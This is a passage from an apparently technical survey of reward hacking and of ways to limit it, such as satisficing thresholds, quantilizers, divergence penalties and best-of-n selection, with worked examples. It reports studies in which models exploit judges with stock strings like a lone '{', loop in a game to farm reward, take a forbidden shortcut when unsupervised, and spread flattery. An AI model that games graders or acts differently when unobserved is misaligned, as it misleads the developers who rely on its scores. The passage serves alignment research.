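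Exploits of a learned reward model have to be persuasive text or odd strings that it overrates, because an answer can't replace the reward model the way a program replaced run_tests(). A reward model can also be slightly wrong about almost anything, while tests are exact about the cases they cover. The two kinds of grader can still fail similarly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model answered yes-or-no questions about each solution, and training rewarded "yes". Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model in training had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

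Turning a graded score into pass or fail removes one route to exploits. With a graded score, an answer that partly fools the reward model earns slightly more than an honest one, so training can improve the trick step by step. With pass or fail, a trick earns nothing until it clears the threshold, so the model must first produce a working exploit by chance. This protects best against exploits that need several changes at once, and hardly at all against those that need only a stock phrase.

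In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied graded rewards in simple grid games. They trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on an observed reward and tracked a hidden one that measured the intended behavior. In a boat-race game, the models learned to step back and forth over one tile. For the two largest models, the observed reward leveled off at about 22 and the hidden reward ended near 0. Completing laps would have earned a higher observed reward, about 50.

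A threshold of 30 would have rejected the exploit but would not have taught the models to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never sampled lap completion, so nothing would have met the threshold. In another game, the 14-billion-parameter model took a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor was present and reached an observed reward of about 40, roughly the maximum, so any threshold that excluded the shortcut would also have excluded honest play.

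They also tried an entropy bonus, which in theory leads toward the equal-count rule. A small bonus made no difference to the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. They suggest that varying individual tokens is a poor way to get a model to try different strategies.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have measured the exploit share under MARA or any other objective that is uniform above a threshold. The available studies either measure variety and average scores or track exploits under ordinary training.

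*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) found that about 90% of responses above a threshold on a learned safety score were safe, and that this share was no greater at higher scores. The remaining 10% roughly estimates the share of responses wrongly accepted, but the model had not been trained against that score.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, come closer to testing this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with language models as pass/fail judges, and counted the wrong answers that the judges accepted. They looked for 14 known tricks, such as answering with a lone "{" or "Thought process:". The untrained model almost never used them (19 times in 174,760 answers), and it didn't learn to use them in 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught it the tricks first, including each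 one in a controlled share of its training examples, from 0.3% to 4%.

They define a trick's exposure as the rate at which the model uses it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. This is *e* in the earlier formula e/(e + g), the base probability of accepted exploits, calculated for one trick. In 12 of their 36 main runs, some trick's share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least five percentage points. The first trick to rise that much had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

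The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. Of two related judges, the more accurate one was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. When few honest answers pass, an accepted trick stands out more from the rest of its group, and training reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly. Difficult prompts therefore raise the exploit share among accepted answers before training and make that share grow faster during training.

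The lowest exposure that led to exploitation was 1.92 accepted answers using the trick per step of 256, or 0.75%. If honest answers passed about 17% of the time, the trick would have made up about 4% of accepted answers under the base-weighted rule. Training pushed it past that share because there was no KL penalty to hold it there. After the first trick took over, it was sometimes replaced by another that the judge accepted more often, so the starting proportions predicted the first exploit but not always the last.

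On the same problems, MARA could suppress short stock exploits while encouraging long, varied ones. A lone "{" that a model writes once in 10,000 answers has a log-probability of about −9 nats, while an honest solution of 300 tokens might have one of about −90. The "{" would then be the anchor, and with β = 0.01 each honest solution would earn about 0.8 more reward than the "{". A direct test would need both kinds of exploit, and people or a reliable answer key to grade the accepted outputs.

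## What happens when the threshold moves

A threshold that rises every time a model meets it can reach the highest score available. At that point, a satisficing objective accepts only the outputs that a maximizer would choose. Simon expected people's aspiration levels to rise and fall with experience, and some training methods likewise set their thresholds relative to the model's latest outputs.

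### How people adjust their aspirations

The economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten proposed a theory of these adjustments in 1962, and Selten restated it more formally in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1998). It describes a decision-maker with several goals and no common scale for trading one against another. A firm might want both profit and market share, for example, without being able to say how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The firm sets an aspiration level for each goal and ranks the goals by urgency. It then adjusts the levels one at a time, as Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, explained:

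1. If the firm can reach all its current levels together, it raises the level of its most urgent goal by one step.
2. If that proves impossible, it tries the next most urgent goal.
3. If it can't reach its current levels together, it lowers one of them until it can.
4. When it can reach every level but can't raise any of them, it stops and carries out the plan.

This procedure pushes each goal as far as the others allow, although it does not maximize a single total. If the goals were scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, an exploit that raised one score without lowering the other would count as progress.

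*Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited* (Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch, 2012) tested the theory on 63 people who each ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. The participants adjusted their levels much as the theory predicts, and those who kept the same goals for longer tended to earn more. *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (Selten, 2008) reported earlier results from the same kind of task. Many participants' levels eventually settled, and some of these participants then broke the theory's rules to look for more profitable levels.

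Selten's lecture also describes an experiment in which people ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. One group had to set goals, which could include the worst default rates the institution should be able to survive. The other group only chose investments, and it took more and more risk as quiet periods passed. Selten attributes this to participants treating quiet periods as evidence of safety, although they had learned nothing about crises. A developer who raises a threshold because scores are climbing and nothing has gone wrong could make the same mistake.

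### When an adapting satisficer becomes a maximizer

*Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) studies a person who chooses repeatedly among a few options with uncertain payoffs. For each option, the person adds up how far its past payoffs were above or below the current aspiration level, *H*. An untried option has a total of zero. The person picks the option with the highest total, so the outcome depends on how *H* moves.

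- A **realistic** person moves *H* part of the way toward the best average payoff that any option has given so far: new *H* = α × (old *H*) + (1 − α) × (best average), with α between 0 and 1.
- An **ambitious** person occasionally sets *H* a fixed amount above the best average. These occasions become rarer but never stop.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that if a person is both realistic and ambitious, the fraction of their choices that go to the option with the highest average payoff approaches 100%, even though they aren't trying to maximize.

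Suppose the options are the three classes in the running example, and the payoff is the proxy reward. If the person starts with good outputs, *H* rises toward 0.8, and the person keeps choosing good outputs until an ambitious period raises *H* to, say, 0.9. Good outputs then fall 0.1 short, so the person tries something else. Once the person tries an exploit, *H* climbs toward 1.0 and the person keeps choosing exploits.

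A realistic person who isn't ambitious may keep the first satisfactory option forever. Gilboa and Schmeidler count this as a failure, because the option may be a poor one. But when the reward model is faulty, it is also protective, because someone who never looks for higher scores seldom finds the exploits.

The person also ends up maximizing, with high probability, if the threshold *H* starts far above every payoff. They are dissatisfied with every option and try each one many times, and *H* then falls to the best average payoff.

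Even a fixed threshold can be too high. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) points out that satisficing is the same as optimizing when the aspiration level lies between the payoffs of the best and second-best options. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) defines the midpoint between those two payoffs as the "optimal" level. In the three-class example, that midpoint is 0.9, and only exploits score above it.

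### Repeating the selection

A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base model does. Suppose a developer trains a model to match the quantilizer's output exactly, then repeats the process with the new model as the base. Outputs that survive the first round have probability

π₁(y) = π₀(y)/q.

The ranking by proxy reward hasn't changed, so the second round keeps the top part of what remains. That part has a total probability of *q* under π₁, and therefore q × q = q² under π₀. Its outputs end up with probability π₁(y)/q = π₀(y)/q². After *k* rounds, the surviving outputs have probability

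π₀(y)/qᵏ,

so *k* rounds at *q* give the same distribution as one round at qᵏ. The guarantee weakens accordingly, from "at most 1/q times as much harm" to "at most 1/qᵏ times".

| Rounds | Equivalent single *q* | Exploit share, keeping the top 10% each round | Average true reward | Exploit share, threshold fixed at 0.7 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.439 | 0.1% | 0.439 |
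| 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.792 | 1% | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.720 | 1% | 0.792 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 100% | 0 | 1% | 0.792 |

With the fixed threshold, every output passes after the first round, so further rounds change nothing.

The lowest score the developer keeps is 0.8 in the first two rounds and 1.0 in the third. A developer who watched only this cutoff would therefore see no warning before exploits took over completely. In the table, the developer breaks ties at random to keep exactly a tenth of the outputs. Keeping every output tied at 0.8 would hold the exploit share at 1%, but ties are unlikely when a reward model's scores vary continuously.

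Gentler selection only delays the result. Keeping the top half doubles the exploit share each round, so exploits still make up all of the outputs after ten rounds. A developer who wants to keep a total fraction *Q* over *k* rounds has to keep Q^(1/k) in each round. For a total of 10%, that is 46% in each of three rounds or 79% in each of ten.

The same accumulation happens when selection is probabilistic. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a process in which someone picks one of *K* generated samples, usually a high-scoring one, and the next model trains on the picks. When *K* is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r(y)) and rescales. After *t* rounds the factor is exp(t × r(y)), the same factor as in the exact solution for training with a KL penalty when λ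 = t. Each round has the same effect as weakening the penalty, even though nobody changes a setting. In the three-class example, exploits make up 6% of outputs after 10 rounds, 35% after 20 and 80% after 30.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the process converges to the original distribution restricted to the highest-scoring outputs. The base-weighted rule gives the same distribution when its threshold is set to the maximum score.

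### Moving thresholds in training

For MARA, which aims for equal probabilities above a threshold, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest a constant threshold if the developer knows the range of the reward, and otherwise an upper percentile of each training batch. The batch comes from the model in training, so a percentile threshold rises as the model's scores improve. In the earlier counting example, with 1,000 good outputs and 9,000 exploits, a model that reached MARA's first target would produce 90% exploits. The top tenth of the next batch would then score 1.0, and good outputs would no longer pass.

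Other methods filter a model's answers, train the model to imitate those that pass, and repeat. GX-Chen and colleagues describe two early examples, STaR (2022) and RAFT (2023), this way. STaR kept reasoning that led to a correct final answer, which is a fixed standard. RAFT kept the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt, so its standard rose as the model improved. ReST (2023) deliberately raised its threshold between rounds of fine-tuning.

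Developers now routinely select training data this way. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, list Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 among the models trained with repeated rejection sampling or best-of-*n*. Many current filters check whether an answer is correct, a standard that doesn't rise as the model improves. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), for example, fine-tuned an AI agent twice on attempts that had passed automatic checks. Its score on turn-based tasks rose from 51.5% to 71.0% after the first round and was 68.5% after the second. On tasks where information arrived continuously, it scored 69.5% before training, 68.5% after the first round and 74.5% after the second. The margins of error are about seven points, so the second round had no clear effect. A fixed threshold would produce this pattern, although training can level off for other reasons.

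Where no automatic check exists, developers still rely on learned preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing. When they trained on the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell, and habits that the reward model favored spread to most responses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a similar finding for a model whose work another model judged repeatedly. These results show the harm of continued optimization, but they don't isolate the effect of a moving threshold.

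Baldo and colleagues' remedy lowers scores instead of moving the threshold. During training, a language model reads samples and writes penalties for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favor, and a judge applies the penalties to every response. If a penalty lowered the exploits' score in the three-class example from 1.0 to 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 would reject them.

### Does selection really multiply exploits?

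The tenfold growth per round is a worst case, because every exploit in the example has the top score. Africa and Mani proved that picking the highest-scoring candidate makes a bad behavior more common if its frequency rises with score, and less common if its frequency falls with score. If the behavior is unrelated to score, selection doesn't change how common it is.

In models deliberately trained to misbehave, the rate of misbehavior usually varied by less than ten percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. Filtering answers with a learned reward model and retraining on the result made cheating on tests and graders less common but sycophancy more common. Retraining on the model's own answers without any selection left sycophancy almost unchanged, at −0.7 points, while retraining on the answers in which the model was most confident raised it by 4.2 points.

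Selection therefore seems to spread flattery, which reward models tend to overrate, more readily than cheating. Africa and Mani suggest that flattery is more stable because it follows a consistent template, while the cheating took many forms. These tests cover only one round of retraining, so they don't show whether the increase compounds.

### Mixing in the original distribution

Ferbach and colleagues also studied a way to stop the accumulation, which is to train each new model partly on samples from the original one. Picking one of *K* samples makes an output at most *K* times as likely. Suppose selected samples make up a fraction *m* of the training data, and let *c* be the largest factor by which any output can become more likely than it was originally. The original samples contribute 1 − m to this factor and the selected ones at most m × K × c, so in the long run

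c = (1 − m) + mKc, which gives c = (1 − m)/(1 − mK).

This works only if *m* is less than 1/*K*, which is equivalent to the condition in Ferbach and colleagues' theorem. With *K* = 10 and *m* = 5%, no output ever becomes more than 1.9 times as likely.

Keeping the top 10% also multiplies probabilities by at most ten, so the same cap applies. In the three-class example with *m* = 5%, the exploit share never exceeds 0.19%, but the average true reward rises only from 0.44 to 0.46. If half of the data is selected, exploits eventually make up about half of the outputs.

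The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator, selecting images that a classifier labelled with high confidence. When they trained only on selected images, classes such as airplanes and animals became steadily more unbalanced. When real photographs made up two thirds of the data, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

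### When nothing clears the threshold

If no output passes, the effect of lowering the threshold depends on how the developer lowers it. Suppose the developer draws 100 outputs, starts with a threshold above every score, and lowers it until one passes. That output is the highest-scoring of the 100, so this procedure is the same as best-of-100. In the three-class example, it returns an exploit 9.5% of the time, compared with 1% for a search that starts with a threshold of 0.7 and returns the first output to pass.

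A quantilizer, which also lowers its threshold on hard prompts, avoids this problem by sampling from the whole top fraction *q* of its outputs instead of taking the best one.

Developers can also drop the prompt. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists methods that remove a prompt when every sampled answer gets the same reward, because the prompt then provides no training signal. On the hardest prompt in the earlier example, the base model writes a passing exploit 0.1% of the time and a passing good answer 0.01% of the time. A group of eight answers then contains a passing answer only 0.9% of the time, so the filter usually drops the prompt. But when it keeps the prompt, the passing answer is an exploit about 91% of the time. The filter saves computation, but it keeps the groups where only an exploit passes.

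### Choosing a threshold by the cost of searching

In the classic theory of search, the right threshold depends on the cost of looking further. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, asked computer science students to write programs that shop for a television. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each store visit cost 15. The best strategy is to buy as soon as the price is 789 or lower, because at 789 one more visit is expected to save exactly the 15 it costs. This threshold stays the same however much time remains.

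If we apply this reasoning to a reward model, the threshold rises as computing gets cheaper. In the three-class example, once an output scores 0.8, only an exploit can improve on it. Another draw has a 0.001 probability of finding one and adding 0.2, so its expected gain is 0.0002. If a draw costs less than that, the optimal rule under this theory is to keep searching until an exploit turns up. The television shopper's threshold can depend on search costs alone because the price tags are reliable, but a reward model's threshold must also depend on how far we can trust the score.

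### Choosing a threshold by the reward model's reliability

Jeremy Gillen makes a proposal of this kind in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*. Gillen starts from a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new data drawn from the same distribution as its training data. The simplest way to get one is to measure the error on examples kept out of training and add a margin for sampling error. The developer then chooses the *q* that gives the best guarantee the bound allows.

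The full proposal represents the proxy as a probability distribution over possible true reward functions. It selects the rule with the best worst-case result across all reward functions consistent with the bound. This rule is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also cuts off the very top of the ranking because the estimates there are too uncertain.

A simpler version, based on average error, illustrates the choice. If people grade *n* outputs from the base model and the errors lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true average error is at most the measured average plus √(1.5/n). As in Carey's guarantee, the true reward is then at least the average proxy reward minus (error bound)/q. The table assumes a measured average error of 0.001 in the three-class example.

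| Graded outputs | Bound on average error | Best *q* | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Error known exactly | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.79 |

With fewer than about 1,000 graded outputs, the best choice is *q* = 1, which means not selecting at all. Statistical methods that use the rarity of errors would need less grading. Purely theoretical bounds tend to be looser. Gillen cites one for a handwritten-digit classifier that limits the error to about 16%, when the estimated true error is 1.8%.

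Under this approach, a developer can justify raising the threshold if the reward model has improved. When the bound on average error halves, the developer can halve *q* and keep the same limit on overestimates. Higher scores for the language model's outputs don't justify raising the threshold, because they don't measure the reward model's accuracy.

### What happens to the bound when the model changes

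Gillen's bound assumes that the graded examples and the later outputs come from the same distribution, and that the proxy stays fixed. Training breaks the first assumption. In the three-class example, the average error is 0.001 under the original model but 0.01 after one round with *q* = 0.1. A developer who ran a second round using the original 0.001 would expect an average error of at most 0.01 but would get 0.1.

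The developer can avoid this by dividing the original measurement by the total fraction, qᵏ, after *k* rounds, or by having people grade new outputs after each round. If the graders found an average error of 0.01 after the first round, and sampling error were negligible, stopping would guarantee a true reward of 0.79, while another round with *q* = 0.1 would guarantee only 0.72, so the developer would have reason to stop.

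Developers also sometimes retrain the reward model between rounds. The zero point of its scale is arbitrary, so the same threshold may be stricter or looser after retraining. If every score in the three-class example fell by 0.2, good outputs would score 0.6 and exploits 0.8, and a threshold of 0.7 would accept only exploits. A developer can avoid this by storing a sample of the original language model's outputs, scoring it again with each new reward model, and setting the threshold at the score that the top tenth of the sample reaches. This threshold shifts with the scale but doesn't rise when the language model improves.

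Gillen acknowledges that the method allows strong optimization only when the developer is very certain about the proxy, and that developers will therefore be tempted to bypass it. One reader pointed out that each small increase in optimization does little extra damage, so developers may notice the problem only after they have gone too far. Gillen replied that developers might be slightly less tempted to change *q* if they derived it from a measurement than if they picked it by hand.

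## Thresholds compared with other restraints on optimization

Gillen's method sets *q* from a measured error but mostly assumes that a quantilizer is the right rule to tune. Developers can also restrain optimization by penalizing distance from the base model, randomizing the selection, lowering suspicious scores, or flattening the reward at the top. Most of these methods keep some preference for higher scores, while a threshold treats everything above it the same.

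### Three rules from one problem

A KL penalty, a chi-squared penalty and a quantilizer all solve the same problem, which is to raise the average proxy reward while staying near the base distribution. They differ in how they measure "near". Write w(y) for the factor by which a rule multiplies the base probability of output *y*, so that π(y) = w(y) × π₀(y). Each rule maximizes

(average proxy reward under π) − β × (average of f(w) under π₀),

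where f(w) is the charge for a factor of *w*, and β is the weight of the penalty (1/λ in the earlier notation).

| Restraint | Charge f(w) | Resulting factor *w* |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | w log w | Proportional to exp(r/β) |
| Chi-squared penalty | (w − 1)²/2 | (r − t)/β above a cut-off *t*, zero below it |
| Cap of 1/q | Zero up to 1/q, infinite beyond | 1/q above a cut-off, zero below it |

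At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another doesn't improve the objective, so under either penalty r(y) − β f′(w(y)) equals the same constant *c* for every output with nonzero probability. The slope f′ therefore determines how w(y) depends on r(y) for these outputs.

For the KL penalty, the slope is log *w* + 1, which falls without limit as *w* approaches zero, so the best rule never drops an output completely. For the chi-squared penalty, the slope is *w* − 1, so *w* rises linearly with the score from zero at t = c − β. With a cap of 1/q, the best rule is the quantilizer, as shown earlier. The Rényi penalties that Zhang, Li and colleagues studied cover the range between the chi-squared rule and the quantilizer's flat rule.

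The table applies the rules to the three-class example, using a KL weight of β = 0.05, a chi-squared cut-off of 0.7 and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1.

| Rule | Factor for good outputs | Factor for exploits | Exploit share | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 6.5 | 355 | 35% | 0.515 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 9.8 | 29 | 2.9% | 0.776 |
| Quantilizer | 10 | 10 | 1% | 0.792 |

These settings illustrate the shapes of the rules and are not matched in strength. A fairer comparison gives all three the same average proxy reward, 0.802. The KL penalty then has an exploit share of 10.7% and an average true reward of 0.695, compared with 1.5% and 0.787 for the chi-squared penalty and 1% and 0.792 for the quantilizer. Most of the improvement comes from replacing the KL penalty's exponential rule, and going from the chi-squared rule to the quantilizer's flat one adds little.

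The ranking depends on the true reward of the outputs that score 1.0. If these were excellent answers with a true reward of 1.0, the settings in the table would have true rewards of 0.870, 0.806 and 0.802, and the KL penalty would be best.

### What a chi-squared penalty controls

The average overestimate under a rule is the average, over base outputs, of w(y) times the reward model's error on *y*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

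√(average of w² × average squared error).

In the three-class example, the average squared error is 0.001, which together with the average of w² limits the average overestimate. At the settings in the table, the average of w² is 130 for the KL penalty, so the average overestimate can't exceed 0.36, and it is actually 0.355. For the chi-squared penalty, the average of w² is 10.4, the limit is 0.10 and the actual overestimate is 0.029. For the quantilizer, the figures are 10, 0.10 and 0.01. A chi-squared penalty acts directly on the average of w², which determines how large the overestimate can be. A KL penalty uses only the logarithm of each factor, so it controls that average much less tightly.

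Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same recommendation from a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base model's behavior, and they define hacking as occurring when optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below the base model's. The three-class example fits this definition well because the two rewards have a correlation of 0.97 under the base distribution, yet a maximizer earns no true reward.

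Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the proxy reward minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation between the two rewards calls for a weaker penalty. They tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. The chi-squared penalty often led to higher true reward than the KL penalty and was less sensitive to its weight. For agents, they recommend comparing the situations that the trained and base policies reach, not only the actions each would take in a given situation.

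### Sampling with pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed how to apply the chi-squared rule without any training. Their method, inference-time pessimism, has two stages:

1. Draw *N* outputs from the base model, score them, and find the cut-off *t* at which the average of (r − t)/β, counting negative values as zero, equals 1.
2. Draw new outputs one at a time. Accept each with a probability that rises in a straight line from zero at the cut-off to one at the maximum score, and return the first one accepted. If *N* draws produce nothing, return one more base output unselected.

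This is Simon's search with a graded threshold. In the three-class example with a cut-off of 0.7, the search accepts a third of the good outputs it draws and every exploit, so exploits are about three times as common as under a flat rule. It takes 29 draws on average, compared with 10 for a flat threshold. Sampling from the exponential rule in the same way would take about 355, because the average number of draws equals the largest factor.

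The theory measures each method's shortfall against an ideal rule that knows the true reward. If a developer knows only the reward model's average squared error, no selection method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a certain multiple of the root-mean-square error, ε. Inference-time pessimism with the right β can guarantee a shortfall proportional to ε. For best-of-*n*, part of the shortfall can grow as ε√n, and even the best choice of *n* can only guarantee a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 would therefore tighten the guarantee by a factor of 1,000 for pessimism but only 100 for best-of-*n*.

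Best-of-*n* also uses a single number to control both computation and the strength of selection. Pessimism separates them, so with β fixed, more draws bring the output closer to the intended distribution without weakening the guarantee. A quantilizer with a fixed *q* has the same advantage, because extra draws only locate the top fraction more precisely.

Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers per problem and tested the method with four reward models. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, and competition mathematics (MATH). The table lists the reward models from smallest to largest and gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini.

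| Task and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K, best-of-*n* | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 ± 4.8 | 14.3 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 5.6 | 21.1 ± 5.6 |
| MMLU, best-of-*n* | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 16.2 ± 6.4 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 ± 3.8 | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 41.5 ± 4.3 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |
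| MATH, best-of-*n* | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-*n* did worse than no selection. With Llama-RM, best-of-*n* was slightly better on all three tasks. Many differences are not statistically significant, and the comparison favors pessimism because the researchers used the best β for pessimism but fixed *n* at 8,192.

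Huang and colleagues suspect that the gap was small because of the tasks. When answers are simply right or wrong, the ideal rule multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and a well-chosen *n* is nearly optimal. This rule is a base-weighted threshold on the true reward, so right-or-wrong tasks suit a flat threshold as long as the reward model's threshold separates right answers from wrong ones.

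### Randomizing the choice

Soft best-of-*n* draws *n* outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λr). It returns an ordinary base output when λ = 0 and approaches best-of-*n* as λ grows. For fixed λ, it approaches the exponential rule of the KL penalty as *n* grows.

The method also caps how much more likely any output can become. If scores lie between 0 and 1, an output gains most when it scores 1 and the other n − 1 candidates score 0. It then wins with probability e^λ/(e^λ + n − 1), and it has *n* chances of being among the candidates, so its probability rises by a factor of at most

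n e^λ/(e^λ + n − 1).

*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) proved that the logarithm of this expression is an upper bound on the KL divergence. For *n* = 1,000 and λ = 3, the largest factor is about 20, compared with 1,000 for ordinary best-of-*n*.

In the three-class example, this protection gives up a lot of true reward. With λ = 3 and many draws, exploits make up only 0.5% of outputs, but ordinary outputs make up 73%, and the average true reward is 0.50. A quantilizer reaches 0.79 with a stricter cap of 10, because it raises the probability of good outputs all the way to the cap. Aminian and colleagues found that softening the choice helps most when the reward model is poor.

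Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, arrived at the same rule while trying to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences train a reward model. They add random noise to every score and pick the highest. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, this is exactly soft best-of-*n*, and more noise acts like a smaller λ. Score differences much smaller than the noise hardly affect the choice at any score level, even between good and bad outputs, whereas a threshold ignores differences among the outputs it accepts. In tests on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, the noisy method did not get worse as *n* grew, unlike ordinary best-of-*n*.

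### Finding where hacking begins

Soft best-of-*n* still needs a value for λ. Khalaf and colleagues proved that the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so there is at most one turning point to find. If the true reward rises before this point and falls after it, they call the point the hacking threshold. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores and finds the setting where the slope of the true reward is zero. For soft best-of-*n*, this is where proxy rank and true reward stop being correlated among the selected outputs. A developer also has to check which way the curve turns, because the true reward can also fall first and then rise, which makes the turning point the worst setting.

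Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries written for one prompt. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except at the top of the ranking, where higher proxy scores meant lower true ones. Even when only the top 5% were misleading, soft best-of-*n* with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* from about *n* = 50 onward. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences produced by a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning found the peak in true reward where there was one. Where the proxy was misleading at every level, the best setting was λ = 0, which is the base model.

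In the three-class example, ordinary best-of-*n* (0.763) and a KL penalty (about 0.70) do worse than the quantilizer (0.792) even at their best settings, so tuning them doesn't compensate for the form of their rules here. But the quantilizer also needs tuning, and the same graded outputs could be used to choose *q*.

Calibration can also miss rare exploits. A sample of 1,000 graded outputs from the example's base model has a 37% chance of containing none. The true reward would then appear to rise with every increase in selection, and calibration would lead to the strongest setting available. A quantilizer chosen without calibration still limits expected damage to at most 1/q times the base model's.

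*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extended the approach by using graded samples to set the weights of several scoring models, including negative weights for misleading models. The gain depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If each model alone picks the right one of two answers 84% of the time, the paper's formula gives a combined accuracy of 99.9% for nine independent models, but only 91% for nine whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more models with that correlation would not raise accuracy above about 92%.

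### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar outputs

Unlike the methods above that use a single reward model, *From Curiosity to Caution* changes the model's ranking of outputs. Its method trains a small network to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for typical outputs. When the network predicts an output's features badly, the output is probably unlike those the network was trained on, and the reward model's score for it may be unreliable. The method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score and then applies best-of-*n*.

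The researchers trained the predictor on GSM8K answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives accuracy at the best *n* and at *n* = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best / final | MATH-500, best / final | BIG-Bench Hard, best / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
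| Familiarity alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On the harder benchmarks, picking the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's scores. The penalty was therefore useful even on problems unlike those the predictor had learned from, but using the scores it was meant to correct led to worse choices there.

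Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer left out the required final line, which the researchers think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. A penalty that mainly enforces a format would help less against fluent, well-formatted exploits.

The paper criticizes Huang and colleagues' approach as too conservative because it holds back all unlikely outputs equally, whether or not the reward model misjudges them. The same criticism applies to a quantilizer. A penalty for unfamiliarity, however, can in principle leave an unusual but well-understood answer unpenalized.

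Developers can combine a threshold with caution, because caution affects which outputs are accepted and the threshold fixes how probability is divided among them. As with the evolving penalties described earlier, lowering the exploits' score to 0.6 in the three-class example would put them below the threshold of 0.7, and the average true reward would be 0.8. The improvement is small on an easy prompt, where the base-weighted rule already returned only 1% exploits. On the hardest prompt in the earlier example, lowering their score would remove the exploits that made up 91% of accepted outputs, but the search would then take 10,000 draws on average.

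The combination fails if good answers to hard prompts look as unfamiliar as exploits. If the penalty lowered both by 0.4, nothing would pass. The combination also does little against exploits that the base model often writes, such as flattery, because they are familiar. The base-weighted rule handles these same exploits worst.

### Rewards that level off

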